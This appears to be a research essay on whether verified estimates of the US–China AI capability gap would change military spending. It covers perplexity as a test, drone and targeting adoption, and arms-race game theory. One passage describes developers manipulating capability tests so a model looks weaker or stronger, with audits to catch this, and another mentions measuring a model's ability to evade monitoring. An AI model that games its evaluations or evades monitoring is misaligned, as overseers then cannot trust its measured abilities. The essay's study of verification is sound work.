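where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L, and lower values mean better prediction. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI used the formula above, the three models gave the correct next token a probability of about 37, 40 and 47 percent, taking the geometric mean.

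This has three advantages for a test between rivals. Nobody has to judge whether an answer is good. The examiner can use text written after the developer finished training the model, so the model cannot have memorised it. The owner's computers need to return only one number, rather than thousands of full answers that a rival could use to train its own model.

A rival can learn something from even one number. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated before publishing its measurements, and that doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

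The figures published so far cannot be used to compare companies. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the trends are comparable, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), adds that scores depend on each model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Longer tokens are generally harder to predict, so they can raise the loss per token of an equally good model. An examiner could correct for much of this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens.

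The companies could also use the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could put together a shared dataset fairly easily. It would be harder for the United States and China, because they would have to agree on how much of the text should be in Chinese.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a more serious objection on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve but pointed out that loss reflects only the first stage of training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The table gives some of the figures that oaoage reports from his article, including capability scores from an index that Anthropic uses.

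| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at predicting text, but it scores 12 points below o3. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart. If a point on this index is about equal to one on Epoch AI's, 22 points is more than a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. Two states could have models with equal perplexity and still be that far apart.

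Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress perplexity misses in open-weight models. By this estimate, capability among reasoning models with the same perplexity rises 52 percent as fast as it does at the open-weight frontier, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 percent. A state whose later-stage training was a year out of date could therefore match its rival's perplexity and still be about six months behind, with a range of four to nine months. The best released Chinese models also trail the American ones by about six months. Ivanov warns that the result may not hold for closed frontier models, so this is only a rough guide.

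Developers can also manipulate the number. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, because it would assign zero probability to a letter that occurred. An auditor would notice this trick, but there are probably subtler ones. A company subject to a limit would want its model to look weak, while a state trying to deter a rival would want its model to look strong and could train it heavily on the kind of text expected in the test.

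To catch such tricks, Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training algorithms and datasets, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. These are among the secrets a state would most want to keep from its rival. Although perplexity reveals little by itself, a suspicious rival could trust it fully only after an inspection that exposed much more sensitive information.

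oaoage reports that Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combination would be harder to manipulate, but rivals would have to agree on a test for each part, and each would reveal something more. For comparing states, perplexity could be a useful check on other results, but it misses too much to settle who leads.

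### Talks between Washington and Beijing

OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves within two weeks of each other, but both are American companies. The American and Chinese governments have moved more slowly. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the two countries' presidents first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, and officials held a dedicated dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement concerns how states may use AI, and each side can comply without revealing how good its AI is. Bucknall and colleagues' 2025 survey predates the September 2026 summit.

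American and Chinese scientists have closer ties than the two countries' officials do. Researchers in the United States and China collaborate more than those in any other pair of countries, and China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. Bucknall and colleagues think verification methods may be a suitable subject for joint research between rivals, unlike work that could improve a rival's AI, expose secrets or let one side plant a hidden weakness in shared software.

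During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements, including a Joint Verification Experiment that helped arms control progress. American and Chinese scientists could similarly try out a supervised AI test, starting with an open-weight model. Both sides could measure that model themselves beforehand, then check the examiner's score against their own results before either gave the examiner access to a secret model.

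## Whether a lead in AI is a military lead

An estimate of who leads in AI, even if both governments trusted it, would have little effect on their defence budgets unless better models made their armed forces stronger. The Cipher Brief, an American national security news site, calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in military terms because armed forces take years to integrate AI.

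Long delays alone do not erase a lead, however. If two armies each need three years to put a new model to use, the leader still gets there first, by the same few months. The lead disappears only if the leader's army is slower than the follower's by more than the lag:

military lead = lag + follower's delay − leader's delay

Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind American ones, and the Chinese army starts using a model six months after its release, while the American army takes 24 months. The American military lead is then 7 + 6 − 24 = −11 months, so the Chinese army would be using the better model.

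These delays are invented, but real ones vary by years. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives two American examples. The LUCAS attack drone was flying in combat less than a year after its maker won the contract. The Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, was not ready for operations until seven years after the Navy ordered its development. A difference of that size easily outweighs a lag of six to eight months.

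### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A military first needs access to its country's best models, and the American military has lost some of that access. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks, and it won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. According to The Cipher Brief, talks failed after the company refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never applied to an American company.

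On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The panel split two to one, and Morse expects the full court to take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

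The Pentagon probably lost little in the quality of the models it could buy. OpenAI's best models were close to Anthropic's, and Steckler notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without the limits Anthropic had demanded. The loss of time may be more serious, because the military had already built Claude into Maven, its main targeting software, and would have to adapt and test the system again with another company's model.

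A lead of six to eight months in AI is therefore a military lead only if the companies and the government can agree on terms. Tests of American models would have given the same results before and after the dispute.

### What the Chinese army asks for

Many of China's best models are open-weight, so the Chinese army can download them and run them on its own computers. Most of the public evidence about how it uses them comes from its requests to suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. None of the projects the paper examined was for a major weapons system, and most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments.

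Later requests name particular models. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes military units that wanted DeepSeek's models for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles, analysing flight paths and producing propaganda. A unit in Anhui Province wanted them for a cyber range, a closed network on which soldiers practise attacks. In May, another project called for DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models that could run on an internal military network without internet access, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

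IANS was summarising the November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China. The committees also reported that people linked to a Chinese military cyber unit had visited the headquarters of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, several times. From these visits the committees inferred, with "moderate confidence", that Z.ai had a link to the unit, but they did not say what the visitors discussed.

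These documents are good evidence of what the Chinese army wants, but they only weakly indicate what it has. The committees identified no live operation in which the army had used DeepSeek, and McFaul and Bresnick caution that public requests cannot support comprehensive claims about adoption. The short deadlines may mean that the army adopts models quickly, or only that it buys many prototypes.

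The Chinese military also uses American models indirectly. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers often use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. One intelligence unit could not let a foreign model handle classified work, so it had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The unit published its paper in 2025, when GPT-3.5 was already far behind the frontier, so an old model was apparently good enough for the job.

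### Small models on small drones

A general-purpose model also has to work with military data, and a country with better models may not have better data. An American official said in 2024 that the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. Ukraine had collected 228 years' worth of drone video by then, according to Forces News, and is offering to share its data with allies such as Britain.

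Most of Ukraine's video comes from cheap analogue cameras, so its quantity does not solve every problem. Kate Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that models could tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian.

The model must then fit on the drone, because a drone most needs autonomy when jamming has cut it off from the data centres where frontier models run. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models perform about 30 percent worse on small onboard devices than in the laboratory, and that models capable of reasoning are far too slow on such devices. He expects large aircraft, such as the unmanned jets that will accompany American fighters, to carry enough compute soon. Small, cheap drones will need large improvements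 in models, chips and batteries.

In Ukraine, the most common form of AI on attack drones is last-mile targeting. The pilot selects an object on the screen, and the drone keeps flying towards it even if jamming breaks the radio link. The Kyiv Independent describes the software as fairly simple and says that much of Ukraine's visual AI relies on free programs such as YOLOv8, which dates from 2023. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for about $70 according to the newspaper, or $300 according to Steckler.

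Even simple software can have a large effect. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, 100 drones with the software would reach as many targets as 500 without it. The founder of The Fourth Law gives similar figures for one brigade that used his product, though he has an interest in the result.

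Drones still need pilots, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 of them in 2025. A National Guard programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* calls the present stage "task-level autonomy". Drones can track a target, help with navigation and guide themselves to impact, but people direct the mission. According to the newsletter Trench Art, AI guidance became common on short-range drones in 2025 and reached longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

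A lead of six to eight months at the frontier hardly matters for drones like these, because both sides can download the software. Chips are also hard to keep from an enemy. Investigators have found Nvidia's Jetson processors in Ukrainian and Russian drones, although Russia has to buy them on the grey market.

Frontier models might still help engineers write drone software or train smaller models. Researchers at a Chinese military university used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that drones could analyse video without a radio link. A better large model could improve the small one, but the small model's abilities would still be limited by what can run on the drone's chip.

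### Integration and testing

Engineers then have to connect the model to sensors, radios and weapons. In Ukraine, fitting new AI software to a drone can take hours because the drones differ so much. Hundreds of friendly systems also interfere with one another's signals. Progress depends on common standards and on engineers near the front. A better model might write some of the connecting software faster, but someone would still have to decide which unit gets which radio frequency.

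Testing can take much longer. Ukraine used to take one to two years to approve an unmanned system and can now approve one in as little as two weeks. It accepts more failures because its drones are cheap and the danger is immediate. An army at peace has less reason to take that risk, particularly with a weapon that selects its own targets.

Skipping tests can also waste time. The American Switchblade drone reached soldiers quickly but performed badly in Ukraine, partly because its makers had not prepared it for such heavy jamming. In May 2025, the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 percent. The cut could get weapons into service sooner, or leave soldiers to discover the faults. The time the United States gains or loses through testing could easily exceed its lead in AI models.

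### Factories and numbers

The Pentagon promised in 2023 that its Replicator programme would deliver several thousand autonomous systems by August 2025, but it had delivered only hundreds by then. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, so even 1,000 would last it less than three hours.

China has a large advantage in manufacturing. Chinese drones make up more than 80 percent of the world's commercial market and 90 percent of the American one, and the United States relies on China for batteries and rare earths. American rules restrict the use of Chinese parts in weapons. One manufacturer told Steckler that drone components cost "literally 100 times more" as a result.

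Quantity can make up for a considerable difference in quality. If one side's drones hit their targets 80 percent of the time and the other's 60 percent, the second side needs a third more drones to hit as many targets. A state that makes several times as many drones as its rival could therefore win this contest with clearly worse AI.

Civilian market share imperfectly predicts wartime production, and the American position could improve. The LUCAS drone came from a company that may have had only about 15 employees, and a Ukrainian drone maker working with a British partner won the first round of a Pentagon competition worth more than $1 billion. But Steckler doubts that the United States could replace Chinese components quickly once a major war began.

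### Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory

Armies also differ in how well they use equipment they already have. The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains this with his adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010). To adopt a military innovation, a state needs enough money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. According to a summary of one of his talks (NSI, 2020), Horowitz finds that the main obstacles are often organisational.

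Expensive innovations that fit existing units should favour rich states, while cheap ones that require new units, careers and tactics should favour states that can reorganise. Cheap drones are mostly of the second type, so American wealth is less of an advantage with them than it was with aircraft carriers.

The US Army's experience with drones supports the theory. In Iraq in 2006, pairing Apache helicopters with drones raised the helicopters' mission success rate from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent, according to the officer in command. From 2014, the Army paired Apaches with the Shadow, a drone that took too long to launch and could not fly in the same weather as the helicopters. Units began leaving their Shadows at home, but the Army kept the programme going until 2025. In 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI software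 update because of doubts about using it in combat.

Probasco and colleagues report that the Chinese army sees AI decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. But inexperienced officers may struggle to tell when a system's advice is wrong. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have little evidence of how its units would perform.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which made many other inventions possible, and suggests that private companies could spread military applications so fast that the first user gains little. *Engines of Power* gives a historical parallel in Russia, which in 1904 became the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat, but whose electrical industry was too weak for it to exploit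 electrification as fully as Britain did.

However, delays in adopting AI in peacetime are a poor guide to delays in war. Steckler expects an all-out war with China to remove most of the barriers to adoption, as the Russian invasion did in Ukraine. If both armies then adopted AI equally fast, the original lag between their models would matter again, at least for software.

### Tasks that can use a frontier model directly

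Much military work is done at desks, where an army can use a large model without putting it on a drone or building a factory. The clearest example is Maven, the American military's targeting system. An American official told Steckler that the military could process fewer than 100 targets a day before it used computer vision, 1,000 with computer vision, and 5,000 once Claude was added.

This fivefold increase shows that frontier models can be valuable in war, but not how much a lead of six to eight months helps. It is the difference between Maven with Claude and Maven without any such model. An older version of Claude might have produced nearly the same increase, since reading reports and filling in forms do not require the hardest reasoning. More targets also do not guarantee better results. Steckler points out that the bombing of Iran struggled to achieve its strategic aims despite its speed.

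A lead is probably worth most in cyber operations. The side with the better model can find a flaw and use it before the other side repairs it, and the operation may take only days. The July tests of Kimi K3 showed how large such an advantage can be, but GLM-5.3's arrival in August suggests that it may be brief.

Weapons researchers can also use these models. In May 2025, a Chinese military laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling with DeepSeek and Qwen. This modelling can help designers judge how visible an object is to radar and heat sensors. A better model might speed up a weapon's design, but the weapon would still have to be tested and produced.

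AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose each of the leader's models speeds up work on the next, so that its best model gains 120 points on a scale like CAISI's in six months, 240 in the next six and 480 in the six after that. If the follower stays six months behind, the gap grows from 120 points to 480 within a year, and the leader's odds of solving a given task rise from twice the follower's to about 16 times the follower's.

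A gap of that size could be decisive in cyber operations. It would matter less for drones unless AI also accelerated testing and factory construction, because six months is little time to develop a new weapon and build it in large numbers. The follower could also narrow the gap through distillation or espionage. Even so, this possibility is the best reason for a defence ministry to care about a lead that has little effect on today's weapons.

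### What to measure besides the models

The value of an estimate of model quality depends on the military task.

| Capability | What model quality reveals | What else an analyst needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | A great deal | Compute available, access to enemy networks |
| Intelligence analysis and planning | Much, if the army has the model | Contracts, quality of data, use in exercises |
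| Weapons research | Something about strength years ahead | Prototypes, test results |
| Large unmanned aircraft | Something, as onboard chips improve | Flight tests, number built |
| Drone swarms | Little so far | Exercises under jamming |
| Cheap attack drones | Almost nothing | Factory output, supply of parts, pilots, hit rates |

Military exercises are particularly useful because they test the model, the equipment and the people together. A state can stage them for show, but a rival that watches several can see whether drones keep working under jamming and how long units take to replace their losses. Factory output is also easier to observe than an unreleased model, since motors, batteries and finished drones leave traces in trade records and satellite images.

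A lead in AI is therefore least informative about military strength where that strength depends on cheap drones, like those both sides in Ukraine rely on. A Pentagon planner who became certain that Chinese models were eight months behind would learn something about how much to spend on protecting American networks, but almost nothing about how many drones China could launch in the first month of a war.

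## What models of arms races say about better information

Even where better AI makes an army stronger, a government might not spend less once it knew the size of the AI gap between it and its rival. Economists study such questions with contests, models in which rivals spend money to raise their chance of winning a prize and nobody gets the money back. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses a contest among companies to explain why they put more capital into AI than its returns to society justify. A similar contest between two states shows when information about relative skill would lower spending on arms and when it would raise spending.

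### A contest over a prize

Suppose that states A and B dispute something worth V to each of them, such as control of a sea lane. A spends x on arms and B spends y. Because of A's AI, a dollar of its arms does the work of r dollars of B's, so A wins with probability

p = rx / (rx + y)

If r is 1, the two states are at parity and the state that spends more is more likely to win. If r is 9, B has to spend nine times as much as A to have an even chance.

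A chooses x to maximise pV − x, and B chooses y to maximise (1 − p)V − y. Each adds arms until the last dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar, which gives two conditions:

V·ry / (rx + y)² = 1 (for A)

V·rx / (rx + y)² = 1 (for B)

Both can hold only if x = y, so each state spends

x = y = V·r / (1 + r)²

| r | Each state spends | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25V | 50% |
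| 4/3 | 0.245V | 57% |
| 3 | 0.19V | 75% |
| 9 | 0.09V | 90% |

Both sides spend less when the gap is large, because B has little hope of winning and A has little fear of losing. News about the gap therefore lowers spending if it shows that the gap is large and raises spending if it shows that the gap is small.

A modest lead reduces spending very little. If A's drones hit their targets 80 percent of the time and B's 60 percent, r is 4/3, and each state spends 2 percent less than at parity. A lead in frontier models gives cheap attack drones a smaller advantage than this, so a confident estimate of the lead would barely change what either state spent on them.

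### Why information alone saves nothing on average

Now suppose that neither state knows whether r is 1 or 9, and both think the two values equally likely. Each has to choose one level of spending for both cases. Averaging each state's condition over the two values of r again gives x = y, and each spends

½ × (0.25V + 0.09V) = 0.17V

If both states learn r before they spend, each spends 0.25V when the gap is small and 0.09V when it is large. Each case occurs half the time, so the average is also 0.17V. Learning r leads the states to spend more in the first case and less in the second, but it does not change the expected total.

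Learning which state leads may not change military spending at all. Suppose both states know that one side's AI makes its arms nine times as effective, but not whose. Then r is either 9 or 1/9, and the formula gives 0.09V in both cases, so each state spends 0.09V before it learns who leads. Learning this tells them who will probably win, but each still spends 0.09V because spending depends only on the size of the gap.

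### Savings from ending worst-case planning

The result changes if both governments plan for the most expensive case, parity, instead of weighing the two cases. Each then spends 0.25V. Once they learn r, each spends 0.17V on average, about a third less. All of the saving comes from the case in which the gap is large, where spending falls by 64 percent. If the states are at parity, their spending stays the same because they had already assumed parity.

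In this model, uncertainty raises military spending only when governments respond to it by assuming the worst, like the defence ministry that buys 5,000 extra drones because it cannot rule out a much stronger rival. A ministry that already bases its purchases on a fair average of the possibilities has no such margin to cut.

One government can save money even if the other learns nothing. If A learns that r is 9 while B still plans for parity, A's best choice is to spend 0.14V, which is 44 percent less than before. A would save more if B also knew.

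Parity is the most dangerous case for A, but for B the most dangerous case is that A is far ahead. In the contest, a state that believes it is far behind spends less, because it is unlikely to win anyway. Real governments may spend more instead. Suppose B wants at least a 25 percent chance of holding out, however much it must spend on arms. It then needs to spend rx/3, which is a third of A's spending at parity and three times A's spending if r is 9. If B had assumed parity and then learned that r is 9, it would have a reason to spend nine times as much.

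### When only one state knows

A state usually knows more about its own unreleased models than its rival does. The table shows the outcomes, in multiples of V, when only one side knows r.

| Who knows r | Spending if r = 1 (A, B) | Spending if r = 9 (A, B) | Average per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.17, 0.17 | 0.17, 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Both | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.09, 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Only A | 0.24, 0.18 | 0.12, 0.18 | 0.18 |
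| Only B | 0.11, 0.22 | 0.11, 0 | 0.11 |
| Neither, and both assume parity | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 |

If only A, the possible leader, knows whether it is ahead, average spending is 8 percent higher than if both states know or neither does. B spends too much on a contest it will probably lose, and A has to arm in response. If only B knows, average spending falls by about a third. B gives up when it is far behind, so A's arms make a difference only when the two are at parity, and A buys fewer of them.

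The American position is closer to the case in which only A knows, since Beijing cannot test the strongest American models. If the gap is large, proof of it would cut the two states' combined spending from 0.31V to 0.18V and leave both better off, counting each state's chance of the prize and its costs. At parity, A would prefer to keep B uncertain. If A could prove a lead at no risk and did not, B could infer that the gap was small. In practice, A may have other reasons for silence, such as the fear that B will copy its methods.

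These results also assume that the prize is worth the same to both states. Suppose it is worth V to A but 3V to B, perhaps because the dispute is close to B's coast. Together they spend 0.75V at parity, V if r is 3, and 0.75V again if r is 9. Spending peaks when A's AI is three times as good, because the higher value B places on the prize then offsets its weaker AI and makes the contest even. Proof of a moderate American lead could therefore raise spending, and even proof of a ninefold lead would save nothing compared with parity.

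### Mutual fear

Rivals are also unsure of each other's motives, which no test of AI models would reveal. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how damaging this uncertainty can be. In its model, two governments each decide whether to acquire new weapons. Nearly all governments would prefer that neither side arm, but would rather arm than face an armed rival unarmed. A few would arm whatever their rival did, and neither government knows which kind the other is.

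An example with invented numbers shows how fear spreads. Suppose a government gains 1 if it alone arms and loses 10 if it is caught unarmed. Governments' costs of arming are spread evenly from 0.5 to 8. If a government thinks its rival will arm with probability q, it will arm when its own cost is below 1 + 9q.

One government in 15 has a cost of arming below 1 and will arm in any case. The risk of meeting one leads governments with costs up to 1.6 to arm too, which raises the share that arms to 15 percent. At that higher risk, governments with costs up to 2.3 also arm, and the share rises to 24 percent, then 36, 50, 66 and 86 percent, until every government arms. If the loss from being caught unarmed is only 5, the process stops when one government in seven arms.

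Baliga and Sjöström found conditions under which an arms race is certain even though both governments would almost certainly prefer to avoid it. They also found that if governments that would arm whatever the other side does are rare enough, talks can reduce the chance of an arms race almost to zero, even when the messages exchanged are unverified. Most governments in their model want the same outcome and mainly need to reassure each other, unlike the states in Fearon's bargaining model.

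An estimate of relative AI capability could still affect this kind of fear by changing how much a state expects to lose if it is caught unarmed. A government that knows it is far ahead may decide it could survive a surprise. But the follower would learn from the same estimate that a surprise would be worse than it had thought. If the follower arms in response, the leader has a new reason to arm too.

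*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that trust has a similar effect on two companies developing a dangerous technology. In one version of the model, each company would stop if it expected the other to stop, but suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never will. When trust is low, both keep going until disaster is certain. When trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. At levels of trust in between, they may stop at once or never stop, depending on what each expects the other to do.

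Faster monitoring can make matters worse at intermediate speeds. A company that will quickly see its rival stop may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Once monitoring is fast enough, the temptation to wait disappears. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may also apply to the United States and China. However, the risk in the model comes from developing the technology, while the danger in an arms race also comes from the rival using it.

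### When states compete to build better AI

The contest also treats r as fixed, although states can spend money to improve their AI. At parity, either state would gain about 0.024V by raising its relative skill by 10 percent, assuming both then adjust their arms. If r is 9, the same improvement would gain the leader 0.015V and the follower only 0.002V. A known large gap would therefore also discourage investment in AI, especially by the follower, unless a single breakthrough could close the gap.

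Most models of technology races measure the risk of a disaster but not the cost of the race. A race can become riskier without costing more, since a state that skips safety tests may spend less.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams.

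If every team's capability is public, the winner chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team and e is the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, the winner's AI has a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster. With the same enmity and a lead of 1, the winner chooses to be completely safe. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

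| Enmity e | Range of capability μ | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The risk is always lowest when the teams do not know their own capabilities, but no verification scheme could bring that about. Verification could realistically take teams that each know only their own capability and let them know each other's as well. That raises the risk between bitter enemies and can lower it between milder rivals, provided that differences in capability are small compared with what a team can gain by cutting corners.

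Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model two states race for a new military technology, and a state whose performance is k wins with probability

e^(mk) / (e^(mk) + e^(mk′))

where k′ is the rival's performance. The parameter m measures how decisive a lead is. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss, and if m is very large, the state that is ahead is certain to win.

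When capabilities become public, rivals may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the calming effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a lead in capability almost guarantees a win. In their worked example, where capability ranges from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is high, public information becomes the more dangerous condition once decisiveness (m) rises above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.5 wins 95 percent of the time.

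The paper illustrates the model with historical cases. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Americans discovered that their rival was slightly ahead, and the government gave new priority to a delayed satellite project. By contrast, countries such as Argentina and Brazil knew they were far behind the nuclear powers and chose not to race. These cases fit the model but do not test it, because each combination of gap and information has only one example, and other causes could explain each case.

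Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states probably see a race as more decisive when they expect rapid progress and are confident about what works. By that standard, AI may be closer to a dangerously decisive race than nuclear weapons were in 1939, because developers can predict part of the gain from more compute. A published estimate that two states were weeks apart could then lead both to take more risks.

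A large gap does not always reduce risk either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a related result in which a larger gap between very hostile rivals increases risk. Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind encourages recklessness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player's position in the race was one of the main influences on unsafe choices. That finding came from exploratory analysis, and the race was short and endangered only the player who took the risk.

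### Hidden progress and public warnings

Visibility is more clearly useful when both sides want to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any time. A disaster becomes possible when the best AI exceeds what safety research can handle. The companies only race when the risk is low, and they hold back when it is high. At levels in between, either racing or restraint can sustain itself.

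Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company can hide its progress for a fixed time before it deploys a model. Restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. If this carries over to states, unreleased models make it harder for two governments to slow down even when both want to, and better information about those models would help.

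Monitoring also has to be affordable. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), monitoring of intensity m fails to catch a cheat in time with probability e^(−mw), where w reflects how much time the other side has to respond. A state keeps to a deal if

e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R

where T is its payoff from cheating successfully, C its payoff from complying and R its payoff from an open race. If T − R is four times C − R, mw must be at least ln 4, or about 1.4. Halving the time available doubles the monitoring required. Neither state will accept monitoring that costs it more than C − R, so fast progress may leave no level of monitoring that is both strong enough and cheap enough.

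A safety warning can also give information to a rival. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes a laboratory with proof that its AI has a dangerous capability. If the laboratory publishes a warning, defenders can repair the weaknesses, but a competitor may conclude that the laboratory has made a breakthrough. The competitor then chooses whether to keep its planned pace or invest in research earlier. This result is more relevant to spending than those of the safety models, although it concerns the timing of an investment more than its size.

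In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of laboratories with such proof are advanced, and the competitor speeds up only if it thinks the chance that the laboratory is advanced is at least 60 percent. Advanced laboratories have more to lose from pursuit, so they warn less often, which makes a warning weaker evidence of progress. Even so, a warning causes the competitor to speed up 61 percent of the time. For public warnings, this falls to 8 percent if the laboratory can also warn defenders confidentially.

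The result depends on the lead being small enough for the competitor to close. If the lead were larger, news of the laboratory's progress would discourage the competitor from investing. As in the arms contest, close rivals spend the most. Ding also cites *The Simple Game Theory of AI Race*, by Biais, Landier and Vives (2026), among models in which the ability to observe a rival affects risk-taking and restraint.

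It is harder to establish whether a warning has ever had this effect. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI soon expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its models for cyber defence. Ding notes that we cannot tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic had also published test results for the model, so a competitor did not have to infer Anthropic's progress from the warning.

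### Attacking before the gap widens

A state that learns it is falling behind could also attack while it still has a chance of winning, which political scientists call preventive war. In Fearon's $100 dispute, two equally strong states can each expect $30 from a war that costs each side $20. Suppose A learns that B's progress in AI will soon cut A's chance of winning from 50 percent to 5 percent. If later settlements reflect the balance of power, A can expect only about $5 by waiting, compared with $30 by fighting now.

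B could promise A $40 permanently, which would leave both better off than a war. But A knows that B would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. With these figures, A attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall below 30 percent. If a war would cost each side $45, A attacks only if it expects its chance to fall below 5 percent. Nuclear weapons would make a war between the United States and China far more damaging than that, which gives each country a strong reason to wait.

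An accurate estimate could prevent such an attack by correcting a follower's mistaken belief that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, or cause one by alerting a follower to a real approaching advantage it had not noticed. The timing of the advantage matters as well as its size. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Bas and Coe (2016) in which a strong state watches a weaker one develop new weapons. In that model, the estimated time until the weapons are ready predicts a preventive attack better than the existence of the programme does.

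AI would be most dangerous in this respect if it threatened nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues report fears that very advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts. But Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fear of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis.

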